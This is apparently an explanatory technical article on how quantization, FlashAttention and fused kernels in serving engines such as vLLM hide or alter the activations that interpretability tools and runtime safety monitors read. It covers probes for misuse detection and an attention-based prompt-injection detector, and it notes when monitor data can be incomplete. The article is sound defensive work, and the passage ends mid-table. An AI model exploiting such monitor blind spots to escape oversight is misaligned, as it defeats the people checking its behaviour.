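# How quantization and fused inference kernels limit access to the internals of deployed language models

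## What do interpretability tools read inside a model, and what does a deployed model keep?

Quantization and kernel fusion make large language models cheaper and faster to run. Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers in fewer bits, usually as small codes that share a scale. Kernel fusion combines several operations into a single program for the graphics processor (GPU), so the intermediate results stay on the chip. Companies that serve language models to many users commonly use both.

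Quantization and fused kernels also affect people who study or monitor a model's internals. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from the values it computes between input and output, and some safety monitors read the same values while the model is answering a user. Researchers mostly develop such tools on unquantized models, in slow software that exposes all these values. The deployed copy of the same model may never store a value that a tool needs, may store it in another form, or may hold it where a tool can reach it only by slowing the service down. These limits matter to whoever runs the model, since a customer who sees only text from an API has no access to the internals anyway.

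### One token through one layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and each block reads the vector and adds its output to it. An activation is any value the model computes while processing a text, whereas a weight stays the same from one text to the next.

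Attention comes first. The layer normalises the residual vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies the result by three weight matrices to obtain queries, keys and values for a number of parallel attention heads. Many models then rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. Take one head, and let $q$ be the current token's query, $k_j$ and $v_j$ the key and value of token $j$, and $d_h$ the length of these vectors. For the current token and every earlier one, the head computes

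$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad z = \sum_j p_j v_j .$$

The $s_j$ are the attention scores. The softmax function turns them into the attention pattern $p_j$, whose weights sum to one. (Some papers also call the pattern "attention scores.") The vector $z$ is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by $p_j$. Another matrix combines the $z$ vectors of all the heads into the attention output, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

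The MLP block normalises the updated vector, expands it to a wider one (14,336 entries in Llama-3.1-8B), applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it back to 4,096 entries and adds the result to the residual stream. The entries of the wide vector are the neurons that some interpretability work studies one by one. Mixture-of-experts models have many MLPs in each layer and a small router that gives each one a score, called a router logit. Only the MLPs with the highest scores run for a given token. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and computes the logits, one number for each vocabulary entry. The software uses these to pick the next token.

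The residual stream grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the attention scores and pattern grow with the square of that length, because every token has a weight for every token before it. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the residual stream after one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. The same layer's attention pattern takes about 17 gigabytes when stored as a full square matrix for each of the 32 heads.

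### What the tools do with activations

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property of the text or of the model's behaviour from an activation. The simplest kind takes a residual vector $h$, computes $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ with trained parameters $w$ and $b$, and treats the result as a probability. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on a middle layer that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones were nearly as accurate as a language model used as a classifier and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google now runs such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Because the monitored model has already computed the activations, the probe is the only extra work. The saving is smaller when the activations are hard to access.

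Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled examples. An SAE rewrites an activation as a short list of active features from a very large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. In the notation of *EasySteer* (2025), the encoder turns the activation $h$ into $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. The vector $f$ has many more entries than $h$, but nearly all of the entries in $f$ are zero. A newer family of tools, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) calls verbalization methods, passes activations to a second language model that describes them in plain words.

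Steering vectors change the model's behaviour. The operator picks a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs. A common way to compute $v$, which *SLAM* (2026) follows, is to take the average activation over texts that show some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. A column of an SAE's decoder matrix can also serve as $v$.

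Probes and SAEs need to read a particular vector, and steering needs to write to one. All three also rely on the vector meaning the same thing in the deployed model as in the model the tool was trained on.

### Why inference software avoids writing things down

A GPU has two main kinds of memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, which can deliver 3.35 terabytes per second, and a 256-kilobyte on-chip store for each processing unit; together these stores deliver more than 100 terabytes per second (*FlashSampling*, 2026). The newer B200 has 192 gigabytes of main memory at 8 terabytes per second. A program that runs on the GPU is called a kernel. A kernel usually loads its inputs from main memory onto the chip, computes, and writes its outputs back (Dao, Fu and colleagues, *FlashAttention*, 2022). The next kernel has to fetch them again.

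During text generation, moving all this data often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can perform roughly 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it needs to fetch one byte. To generate one token for one user, the GPU fetches every weight (two bytes) and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Serving many users together helps because the GPU can use each fetched weight for all of them. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each user's text has its own stored keys and values, so attention stays limited by memory however many requests run together.

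Quantization and fusion both reduce this memory traffic. Eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes, and an H100 takes at least 4.8 milliseconds to read them once. With 4-bit weights, the minimum is about 1.2 milliseconds. Fusion avoids writing intermediate results to main memory and reading them back between operations. *FlashSampling* merges the model's final matrix multiplication with the random choice of the next token, so the logits never go to main memory. This cut the time per token by up to 10% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and up to 3% for one with 32 billion.

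Memory traffic accounts for only part of the delay. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of seven to eight billion weights serving one request at a time. The modest L4 GPU reached 81% of its peak memory speed, but the H100 reached only 27%, so the calculation above overestimates the speed users get on the fastest chips. Part of the remaining delay can come from the processor that launches the kernels one after another, which is why engineers also record sequences of kernels as CUDA graphs and replay them.

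A value is materialised when a kernel has written it to main memory, where another program can read it. Training software materialises many values because the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, reuses them. Inference has no backward pass, so the software only has to keep the weights and the KV cache from one token to the next. The KV cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the software would otherwise have to recompute. Nearly everything else either stays on the chip or sits briefly in a buffer that a later kernel overwrites.

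### The research run and the serving engine

By contrast, a researcher usually runs the model in full precision (16-bit or 32-bit numbers) and in eager execution, where Python starts the operations one by one. The researcher attaches hooks, which are pieces of code that read or change a value as it passes a given point. *The Hook System*, a manual page for the popular research library TransformerLens, shows how a single call returns the logits and every activation that has a hook point. The library's *TransformerBridge Model Structure* page lists hook points for the residual stream, the normalised vectors, the queries, keys and values, the raw attention scores, the attention pattern and the inside of the MLP. Setting one attention head to zero to see what happens takes a few lines of code.

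A serving engine is software that runs a model for many users at once, and it breaks most of these assumptions. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, notes that the research libraries run one experiment at a time and don't keep track of user requests, whereas an engine such as vLLM packs tokens from many requests into one array and changes the packing at every step. Row 40 of the array may hold a token from one person's prompt at one step and a token from someone else's answer at the next. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, state that vLLM by itself does not support reading or changing important internal states, and they wrote a plug-in that does. But Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, say that vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine, have limited mechanisms for this. Alfano, Stein and colleagues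 (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, still manage to run a probe on the residual stream inside both engines.

### Three ways to lose a value

Some values never reach main memory. Yu and colleagues tried to read a list of points in a layer of a small Qwen3 model on vLLM, and could read all of them except the attention scores and the attention pattern. The engine computes attention with FlashAttention-style kernels, which use the pattern piece by piece on the chip and then discard it. A hook placed around such a kernel can't read the pattern, because hooks read tensors in main memory and the kernel never writes the pattern there.

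Other values do reach memory, but in changed form: rounded, rescaled, or expressed in different coordinates. The attention kernels of *MpFA* (2026) take queries and keys as 4-bit numbers in blocks of 16, each block with its own scale, so a tool that reads the codes without the scales gets nonsense, and a tool that applies the scales gets an approximation. Rounding is not the only culprit. Khatri found that in vLLM's version of Llama-type models, a layer hands over its MLP output and the residual stream as two separate tensors and leaves the addition to the next layer. A naive hook picks up the MLP output, which has exactly the shape of a residual vector, and the probe behind it will score the wrong thing without raising any error. (A steering vector fares better here. Added to the MLP output, it ends up in the residual stream all the same.)

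Other values are in memory in usable form, but reading them slows the engine or breaks one of its optimisations. Yu and colleagues measured an earlier version of vLLM Hook that copied activations to the host computer while the model waited and prevented the replay of CUDA graphs. With one request arriving per second, the typical wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. Better engineering can largely fix this kind of problem. The version that Ko and colleagues released in November 2026 keeps the CUDA graphs, and they report only a small overhead.

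None of the three permanently prevents the operator from obtaining a value. Every activation follows from the weights and the tokens, so whoever holds both can run the text again with hooks in place and compute whatever the first run discarded. An operator can also recompute only part of the run, as vLLM Hook does when it saves the queries and keys of selected heads and rebuilds their attention weights afterwards. Most of the restrictions are therefore practical, but they can still rule out a second run. A full one needs more computing time and perhaps memory for a second copy of the model, and its result may come too late to stop an answer that the user is already reading. If the second copy uses different precision or different kernels, its numbers also differ slightly from those that produced the answer.

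### Which values the methods need

How much these limits matter depends on which internals people want to read. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, surveyed 20 published methods before building a serving system for interpretability tools. They sorted the papers into ten groups, chose one representative method for each, and recorded where in the layer that method acts and whether it reads or writes. The counts below treat every paper as if it worked like its group's representative.

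| Where the method acts | Methods that only read | Methods that write | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the MLP | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Attention pattern | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Router logits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Queries, keys and values | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 20 act after the MLP, where the layer's result joins the residual stream (one of them acts after attention as well). This makes access easier, since the residual stream is about the easiest thing to find in a serving engine. Blum and colleagues say that the forward pass already writes to memory every value their system exposes, except the attention pattern. This slightly overstates the case, since they concede elsewhere that some tools force the engine to split a fused kernel, which slows it down.

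Seven of the methods only read, which makes them the most like monitors, and four of those seven need the attention pattern, the only value on the list that a standard engine does not store. Three of the four detect hallucinations, and the fourth is used to study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training. These proportions deserve little weight because the sample is small and Blum and colleagues chose it to guide the design of a product. The sample also omits much of what researchers do with hooks. For example, none of the 20 methods, as Blum and colleagues classify them, accesses the individual neurons inside the MLP.

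## Why does FlashAttention hide the attention pattern, and how can it be recovered?

FlashAttention keeps the attention pattern out of main memory without changing the output of attention. Recovering one row of the pattern for each head takes little compute and memory, but recovering the full matrix takes a lot, so the difficulty depends mostly on how much of the pattern a tool needs.

### Standard attention writes out the whole pattern

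Take a text of $N$ tokens and one attention head, and stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with $N$ rows each. For all the tokens at once, the attention formulas become

$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV,$$

where the softmax acts on each row separately. $S$ contains the attention scores, $P$ is the attention pattern, and row $r$ of $O$ is the vector $z$ for token $r$. A token in a language model may not look at later tokens, so the software sets the scores above the diagonal to minus infinity and the softmax turns them into zeros.

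Dao and colleagues describe the usual implementation as three steps. The first writes $S$ to main memory, the second reads $S$ and writes $P$, and the third reads $P$ and writes $O$. $P$ is an ordinary tensor between the second and third steps, so a hook can read or change it there.

$S$ and $P$ each have $N^2$ entries. The 17 gigabytes mentioned earlier for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at 16,384 tokens are 16 GiB, or 512 MiB per head (a MiB is $2^{20}$ bytes, slightly more than a megabyte). All 32 layers take 512 GiB, enough to fill almost seven H100s. Software that doesn't need to keep the patterns can overwrite each layer's patterns with the next layer's, but it still has to move all of them to main memory and back.

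Dao and colleagues measured this traffic and the running time on GPT-2 medium, a small older model, with a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For a forward and a backward pass, standard attention moved 40.3 gigabytes and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention moved 4.4 gigabytes and took 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did 13% more arithmetic.

### The running maximum and the running sum

FlashAttention cuts $S$ into tiles that fit on the chip, typically with 64 or 128 rows and columns. In *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), the kernel loads one block of queries and then goes through the keys and values block by block. The softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on a sum over its whole row, which is incomplete until the kernel has processed all the keys.

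The solution, known as online softmax, goes back to Milakov and Gimelshein (2018). For each query the kernel keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far, $m$; the sum of the exponentials so far, $\ell$, measured relative to $m$; and an unfinished output, $o$. They start at $-\infty$, 0 and 0. When block $b$ of keys arrives, the kernel computes its scores $s_j$ and updates all three:

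$$m_b = \max\big(m_{b-1},\ \max_{j \in b} s_j\big)$$

$$\ell_b = e^{m_{b-1}-m_b}\,\ell_{b-1} + \sum_{j \in b} e^{s_j - m_b}$$

$$o_b = e^{m_{b-1}-m_b}\,o_{b-1} + \sum_{j \in b} e^{s_j - m_b}\, v_j$$

Subtracting the maximum prevents the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor $e^{m_{b-1}-m_b}$ converts the earlier sums to the new maximum. (In Dao's printed algorithm this factor has a stray inverse in the line for the output. Blum and colleagues print it correctly.) After the last block, the kernel divides $o$ by $\ell$ to get $z$. It can also compute

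$$L = m + \log \ell = \log \sum_j e^{s_j},$$

and the final weight of key $j$ is then $p_j = e^{s_j - L}$.

Suppose a row has three scores, with 1 and 2 in the first block and 3 in the second.

| | After the first block | After the second block |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum $m$ | 2 | 3 |
| Running sum $\ell$ | 1.368 | 1.503 |
| $m + \log \ell$ | 2.313 | 3.408 |
| Weight of key 1 | 0.269 | 0.090 |
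| Weight of key 2 | 0.731 | 0.245 |
| Weight of key 3 | – | 0.665 |

Computed from the first block alone, the second key's weight is 0.731. Its final weight is 0.245, because the third key receives most of the weight. The final weight depends on the complete $L$, and by the time the kernel has computed it, the first two scores are no longer on the chip. FlashAttention-2 doesn't compute even the provisional weights. It divides by $\ell$ only at the end, and applies the division to the output, which by then combines the contributions of all the keys.

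The attention pattern also can't be worked out from the output $z$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 128 entries of $z$ and the requirement that the weights sum to one give 129 equations, so for a row with more than 129 keys, infinitely many patterns would produce the same $z$.

In FlashAttention, every weight contributes to the output as in standard attention, apart from rounding. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, distinguishes it from methods that save work by ignoring some tokens, because its memory use grows in proportion to $N$ but its arithmetic still grows with $N^2$. Since FlashAttention uses the full set of weights, the attention pattern is well defined, and a tool that recomputes it recovers the weights the model used.

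### What the kernel returns

FlashAttention writes the output $O$ to main memory and, if the calling program requests it, one value of $L$ per row. Training needs $L$ because the backward pass uses the attention pattern to compute gradients. The kernel stores $L$ instead of the pattern's $N^2$ weights and rebuilds each tile as $\exp(S - L)$. For 16,384 tokens, the $L$ values of one head take 64 KiB in 32-bit numbers, while the pattern would take 512 MiB in 16-bit numbers.

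During inference, most programs don't ask for $L$. In vLLM's FlashAttention backend, the ordinary call requests only the output, although the backend can return $L$ during generation. This is useful when several GPUs each process some of the keys of a long text. If two of them arrive at outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ with totals $L_1$ and $L_2$, the correct output for all the keys is

$$z = \frac{e^{L_1} z_1 + e^{L_2} z_2}{e^{L_1} + e^{L_2}}.$$

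The software to produce $L$ thus already exists in the engine, but an operator who wants it for interpretability has to change the call.

### Going back to the slow implementation

Many researchers first run into the missing pattern through `output_attentions`, an option in Hugging Face's Transformers library that makes a model return the attention pattern of every layer. In the Hugging Face forum post *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user wanted faster attention for Whisper, a speech-recognition model, but also needed the time at which each word was spoken, a feature that switches the option on. The user could not see why the fast kernels didn't support the option, since the slow implementation seemed to do nothing special to collect the weights. The slow implementation needs no extra step because it already writes the full pattern to memory,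 which the fast kernels don't do.

Hugging Face calls the slow implementation eager attention. The name is confusing because a model in eager execution may still use a fused kernel that runs attention as a single operation. By default, the library calls PyTorch's SDPA (scaled dot product attention) function, which picks a fast kernel for the hardware. According to Hugging Face's *GPU* guide, if the user requests `output_attentions` under SDPA, the library prints a warning and switches to the eager implementation. If the user has selected FlashAttention directly, the library prints a warning and returns an empty value instead of the attention weights.

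Hugging Face's *Attention backends* page documents a function that changes the attention implementation of a loaded model without reloading it. A researcher can therefore run most texts on the fast path and switch to eager attention for the few whose patterns matter. Eager attention also lets a hook alter $P$ before the model multiplies it by $V$. However, its memory use grows with $N^2$. With `output_attentions` on, the patterns of Llama-3.1-8B take a manageable 2 GiB for a text of 1,024 tokens, but 512 GiB for a text of 16,384.

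Even when the attention pattern is written to main memory, a hook may not be able to capture it. Transformers' *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA* records a bug that affected some layers of Google's Gemma 4. SDPA's fast kernels could not handle these layers, so the function silently fell back to its basic implementation, which wrote out the full matrix of scores and ran out of memory on long texts. A hook around the attention call would not have captured this matrix, because it was a temporary value inside the function and a hook can access only the function's inputs and outputs.

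### Recomputing only the rows a tool needs

A tool that has the queries and keys can compute any entry of the pattern separately:

$$p_{rj} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} - L_r\right).$$

The tool doesn't need $L$ for a complete row, because it computes every score in the row and can normalise them itself. $L$ saves work when the tool needs only a few entries from each of many rows. For example, LLM-Check, one of the hallucination detectors in the survey by Blum and colleagues, uses the diagonal of the pattern, which holds each token's attention weight on itself. With $L$, computing the diagonal for 16,384 tokens takes 16,384 dot products per head. Without it, the tool has to compute all 134 million scores on and below the diagonal to normalise those entries.

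vLLM Hook does not use $L$ when it rebuilds attention weights from saved queries and keys. Ko and colleagues' sample configuration for Granite 3.1, an IBM model with eight billion parameters, lists 41 heads in 13 layers and saves only the last token's query. For a 16,384-token prompt, this requires computing about 672,000 attention weights, while the full patterns of the same heads would have 11 billion entries.

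The configuration is for Attention Tracker, a method for detecting prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to make the model disregard its instructions. The method adds up the chosen heads' attention to the original instruction, and a low total suggests that the model is following other text instead. Ko and colleagues list two further uses of attention: ranking documents by their relevance to a question, and identifying the database columns that a question refers to, using a single head at the position where the answer begins. The prompt-injection and database methods need only one row per head, so the missing square matrix affects them little.

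The same holds during generation. Each new token adds one row per head. At a length of 16,384 tokens, that row takes 32 KiB, or 32 MiB across all the heads and layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Memory use grows quadratically with prompt length only when a tool needs the rows of every prompt token.

To get the same pattern as the kernel, the tool must save the queries while the engine is computing them, because the KV cache holds keys but not queries. It must save them after the position-dependent rotation, since the cached keys are already rotated. In many models, several query heads also share one set of keys (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys), so the tool must match each query head to the right set.

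The kernel may do more to the scores than scale them. vLLM's call can pass it a limit on how far back a token can attend, a cap on the size of the scores, a bias that depends on distance, and attention sinks. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use such sinks. Each head has a learned extra score that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* page explains that the library handles this with FlexAttention, a PyTorch framework for customising fused attention, by computing ordinary attention first and then using $L$ to correct the result for the sink. A tool that rebuilds the pattern without the sink gets weights that are too large. If vLLM keeps the KV cache in 8-bit numbers, it also quantizes the queries, so a recomputation from 16-bit queries will be slightly off.

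Researchers who use Hugging Face's Transformers library can build the recomputation into the model, because the library accepts custom attention functions that can return weights along with the output. Such a function could call the fast kernel for the output and separately compute a few rows of the attention pattern. Hugging Face warns that the library passes no mask if the researcher doesn't also register a matching mask function. Tokens will then silently attend to later ones unless the attention function itself prevents it.

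### FlashInspect changes the kernel

Blum and colleagues instead modified the kernel to export attention weights while the scores are still on the chip. Their variant, FlashInspect, replaces FlashAttention in their serving system, OrigaMI, when a tool needs attention weights. Exporting the whole pattern would again require $N^2$ memory, so FlashInspect exports only the weights that reach a threshold $\tau$.

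The kernel can't apply the threshold directly because it doesn't know the final weights until the end of the row. It therefore tests the provisional ones. After updating $m$ and $\ell$ for block $b$, it keeps the position and score of every key $j$ in that block for which

$$e^{s_j - m_b} \ge \tau\, \ell_b ,$$

which means that the key's weight among the keys seen so far is at least $\tau$. When $L$ is complete, a second, smaller kernel computes the final weight $e^{s_j - L}$ of each candidate and discards those below $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$ in the example above, FlashInspect rejects the first key (0.269), keeps the second (0.731) and keeps the third (0.665). The second kernel then drops the second key, whose final weight is 0.245.

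This procedure may temporarily keep keys that end below $\tau$, but it never misses one that ends at $\tau$ or above. The provisional weight of key $j$ is $e^{s_j - L_b}$, where $L_b = m_b + \log \ell_b$ is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials so far. Each further key adds a positive term to that sum, so $L_b$ can't fall and the weight of an earlier key can't rise. A key that ends at $\tau$ or above must therefore have passed the test when the kernel first processed it. Blum and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that $\ell$ only grows, but $\ell$ can fall when the maximum rises. If the third score in the example were 5 instead of 3, $\ell$ would drop from 1.368 to 1.068.

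The weights in a row sum to one, so at most $\lfloor 1/\tau \rfloor$ of them can reach the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.05$, that is at most 20 per row, however long the text is. For 16,384 tokens, the result has at most 327,680 entries per head, compared with 134 million weights on and below the diagonal.

The list of candidates needs more space than the final list because the first keys in a text are compared with few others and pass the test easily. FlashInspect reserves 16 times the final list's maximum size. This is usually enough, but the space can run out if the scores climb steeply from one block to the next. Every block can then add $\lfloor 1/\tau \rfloor$ candidates, and a text of 16,384 tokens has 128 blocks of 128 keys. If the space does run out, the kernel flags that request's result as incomplete. Blum and colleagues never saw this flag set in their experiments, but a monitor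 that faces deliberate attacks would still need a rule for flagged requests.

They measured the cost on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with inputs of 16,000 tokens and outputs of 2,000.

| | Increase in mean time between tokens | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInspect | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Recomputing the scores | 22.7% | 19.9% |

Blum and colleagues describe FlashInspect's overhead as about 4.5 times lower, which fits the delay between tokens, but the ratio for throughput is just under four. They also don't say how much of the attention pattern the recomputation rebuilds. A tool in the style of vLLM Hook that recomputes one row for a few dozen heads should add much less than 22.7% overhead, so the comparison mainly applies to tools that need attention weights from the whole text.

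A threshold also works for a detector that treats the strong links between tokens as a graph, as one of the surveyed hallucination detectors does, but it works badly for tools that add up attention weights. If a head spreads 60% of its attention evenly over an instruction of 200 tokens, each token gets 0.003, and a threshold of 0.05 removes them all. Attention Tracker would then record none of that attention. LLM-Check takes logarithms of the diagonal weights, so the small weights that a threshold removes affect its result most. Blum and colleagues expect that FlashInspect could export chosen positions without structural changes to the kernel, but they haven't built this.

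### Models that need not form keys and values for each head

Recomputation assumes that there are keys to save, but in some models the engine can skip computing them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V2* (2024) introduced multi-head latent attention to shrink the KV cache. For each token $j$, a layer computes one short vector $c_j$ with 512 entries, called the latent, and all 128 heads derive their keys and values from it. For one head, $k_j = W_K c_j$ and $v_j = W_V c_j$. The cache stores the latent instead of the keys and values.

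The engine does not have to expand the latent again, because the matrices can move to the other side of the calculation:

$$q \cdot k_j = q^\top W_K c_j = (W_K^\top q) \cdot c_j, \qquad \sum_j p_j v_j = W_V \sum_j p_j c_j .$$

It can multiply the query by $W_K^\top$ once and compare the result with every latent directly. It can also average the latents and then apply $W_V$ once. Engineers call this absorbing the matrices, since $W_K$ can merge with the matrix that produces the queries and $W_V$ with the one that combines the heads' outputs.

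The usual rotation of queries and keys would break the first equation, because it depends on position and would come between the query and $W_K$. DeepSeek-V2 therefore puts the position information in a separate 64-entry key $k^R_j$, shared by all heads, and gives each head a matching extra query $q^R$. In total, the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas full keys and values for 128 heads of 128 entries would take 32,768.

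vLLM uses both forms. According to its documentation, it normally expands the latents into keys and values for each head when it processes a prompt, which needs less arithmetic, and uses the absorbed form when it generates tokens, which needs less memory traffic. A hook that reads the keys of a particular head may thus work on the prompt and then find nothing of the expected shape once the answer begins.

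The pattern itself is as recoverable as before. A tool computes the scores from the latents as

$$s_j = \frac{(W_K^\top q) \cdot c_j + q^R \cdot k^R_j}{\sqrt{128 + 64}}$$

and applies the softmax. The divisor stays at $\sqrt{192}$ although the vectors that the kernel compares now have 576 entries, so a tool that infers the divisor from their length gets a pattern that is too flat. If a tool needs the keys of a particular head, it can multiply the cached latents by that head's $W_K$. The keys are in memory in a different form, and one matrix multiplication restores them.

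### Which methods suffer

Hiding the attention pattern most affects methods that depend on knowing which tokens a head attends to. These include attention-based detectors of hallucinations and jailbreaks, and much of the basic research on attention heads, which often starts with a picture of the pattern. For example, a head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word is much easier to recognise from its pattern than from its output.

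Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors that use the residual stream or head outputs don't need the attention pattern, so they still work with FlashAttention. The kernel has to write each head's output to memory for the next operation, and the output buffer in vLLM's FlashAttention backend holds the $z$ vector of every head for every token. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares DMI, a tool for capturing internals, with vLLM's built-in extraction of hidden states on Qwen3-4B. DMI made about 438 captures in each forward pass, including the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, and each head's $z$, while the built-in feature captured 37 tensors, all hidden states.

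Some experiments that seem to require the pattern can also use the output instead. Transformers has an option called `head_mask` that switches off whole heads by multiplying their patterns by zero, and Hugging Face lists it, like `output_attentions`, as unsupported under SDPA. But a head's output is a weighted sum, so setting $z$ to zero has exactly the same effect as setting all the weights to zero. (With latent attention this requires an engine that keeps $W_V$ separate from the output matrix, as vLLM does.)

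Changing individual attention weights is harder than reading them, because recomputing the pattern afterward doesn't change the output the model has already used. A researcher who wants to cut the link between two tokens can return to eager attention or use FlexAttention, which accepts a function that modifies each score before the softmax. Setting a score to minus infinity removes the link and redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens. To avoid this redistribution, the researcher can leave the kernel unchanged and correct its output. If $L$ is available, the link's weight can be computed as $p_j = e^{s_j - L}$. Subtracting $p_j v_j$ from $z$ before the next matrix multiplication then gives the same result as standard attention with that one weight set to zero.

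## Which other values disappear or change meaning when operations are fused?

Fusion also hides values outside attention. In a quantized model, the engine merges the small operations between the matrix multiplications, and some activations then reach main memory only as 8-bit or 4-bit codes. A tool can rebuild most of these with little computation. Larger errors come from fusions that leave a tensor in memory with the expected shape but a different meaning. Reading a value can also undo a fusion, which slightly changes the model's output.

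### From sixteen kernels to eleven

PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* lists the kernels that vLLM runs for one layer of Qwen3 when the inputs to the matrix multiplications are in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Without fusion, there are 16. The list shows which values a hook could find in main memory.

| | Kernel without fusion | What it writes | In main memory after fusion? |
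|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalise the attention input | Normalised vector, 16-bit | No |
| 2 | Quantize | The same vector, FP8 | Yes, FP8 |
| 3 | Multiply by the query, key and value weights | Queries, keys and values, 16-bit | Yes, 16-bit |
| 4 | Split the result | The same values, separated | Merged with 5 and 6 |
| 5, 6 | Normalise queries; normalise keys | Queries and keys before rotation, 16-bit | Yes, 16-bit |
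| 7 | Rotate | Rotated queries and keys, 16-bit | Yes, 16-bit |
| 8 | Attention | Head outputs $z$, 16-bit | Yes, 16-bit |
| 9 | Quantize | Head outputs, FP8 | Yes, FP8 |
| 10 | Multiply by the output weights | Attention output, 16-bit | Yes, 16-bit |
| 11 | Normalise the MLP input | Normalised vector, 16-bit | No |
| 12 | Quantize | The same vector, FP8 | Yes, FP8 |
| 13 | Expand to the wide MLP vectors | Gate and up vectors, 16-bit | Yes, 16-bit |
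| 14 | Apply the nonlinear function | Neurons, 16-bit | No |
| 15 | Quantize | Neurons, FP8 | Yes, FP8 |
| 16 | Shrink back | MLP output, 16-bit | Yes, 16-bit |

Kernels 1 and 11 also add the previous block's output to the residual stream and write the sum back to memory in 16 bits. They do this with or without fusion, so the residual stream remains available.

The fused column describes vLLM after `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, has merged kernels 1 and 2, 4 to 6, 11 and 12, and 14 and 15, leaving 11 kernels. The three 16-bit vectors marked "No" now exist only on the chip, between being computed and being rounded to FP8. The compiler can't merge anything into the matrix multiplications or attention, because vLLM registers both as custom operators that are opaque to the compiler. The result of every matrix multiplication is therefore still written to memory in 16 bits, and the lost values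 are all computed between one multiplication and the next.

Which values disappear depends on the kernel library as well as the model. The fused column applies when each token has a single scale for its FP8 codes. Another common scheme gives each group of entries its own scale, and vLLM then normally multiplies the matrices with a library called DeepGEMM. This library needs the scales in a special format that vLLM's fusions don't support, so vLLM normalises and quantizes in separate kernels. The sequence then has 14 kernels, and all three 16-bit vectors are stored in memory again. PyTorch tested published FP8 versions of Qwen3-8B from Red Hat, with one scale per token, and from Qwen, with one scale per group. A hook could read the 16-bit neurons in Qwen's version but not in Red Hat's.

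PyTorch's engineers then replaced most of the kernels with their own, written in a language called Helion. Their version also merges the normalisation of queries and keys with the rotation, reducing the number of kernels to 10. Queries and keys now appear in memory before normalisation and after rotation, but not in between.

### Rebuilding the 16-bit values

The lost vectors are easy to recompute because their inputs are still in memory. Qwen3 normalises a residual vector $h$ with $d$ entries by dividing it by its root mean square and multiplying each entry by a learned weight $\gamma_i$:

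$$\hat h_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2 + \epsilon}} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A tool that has the residual stream can do the same. For the neurons, it needs the two vectors that kernel 13 writes, the gate vector $g$ and the up vector $u$. In Qwen3-8B each has 12,288 entries, one per neuron, and neuron $i$ is

$$n_i = \frac{g_i}{1+e^{-g_i}}\, u_i .$$

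The tool has to copy $g$ and $u$, or compute $n$, before a later kernel reuses the buffer.

The recomputed neurons differ slightly from the ones the model used, because the next matrix multiplication takes the FP8 codes as input. Multiplying those codes by their scale gives the values that influenced the answer. The recomputed 16-bit values suit a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on full-precision neurons.

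### The fusions in vLLM

vLLM has four optimization levels, from `-O0` to `-O3`. According to vLLM's *Optimization Levels*, `-O2` is the default and `-O0` switches off compilation, CUDA graphs and all the fusion passes. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists what each pass merges. The table shows the passes that matter most on Nvidia GPUs, as of late November 2026.

| Fusion | What no longer reaches memory | Default | Typical speed-up |
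|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and quantization | Normalised vector in 16 bits | Conditional | 1–4% |
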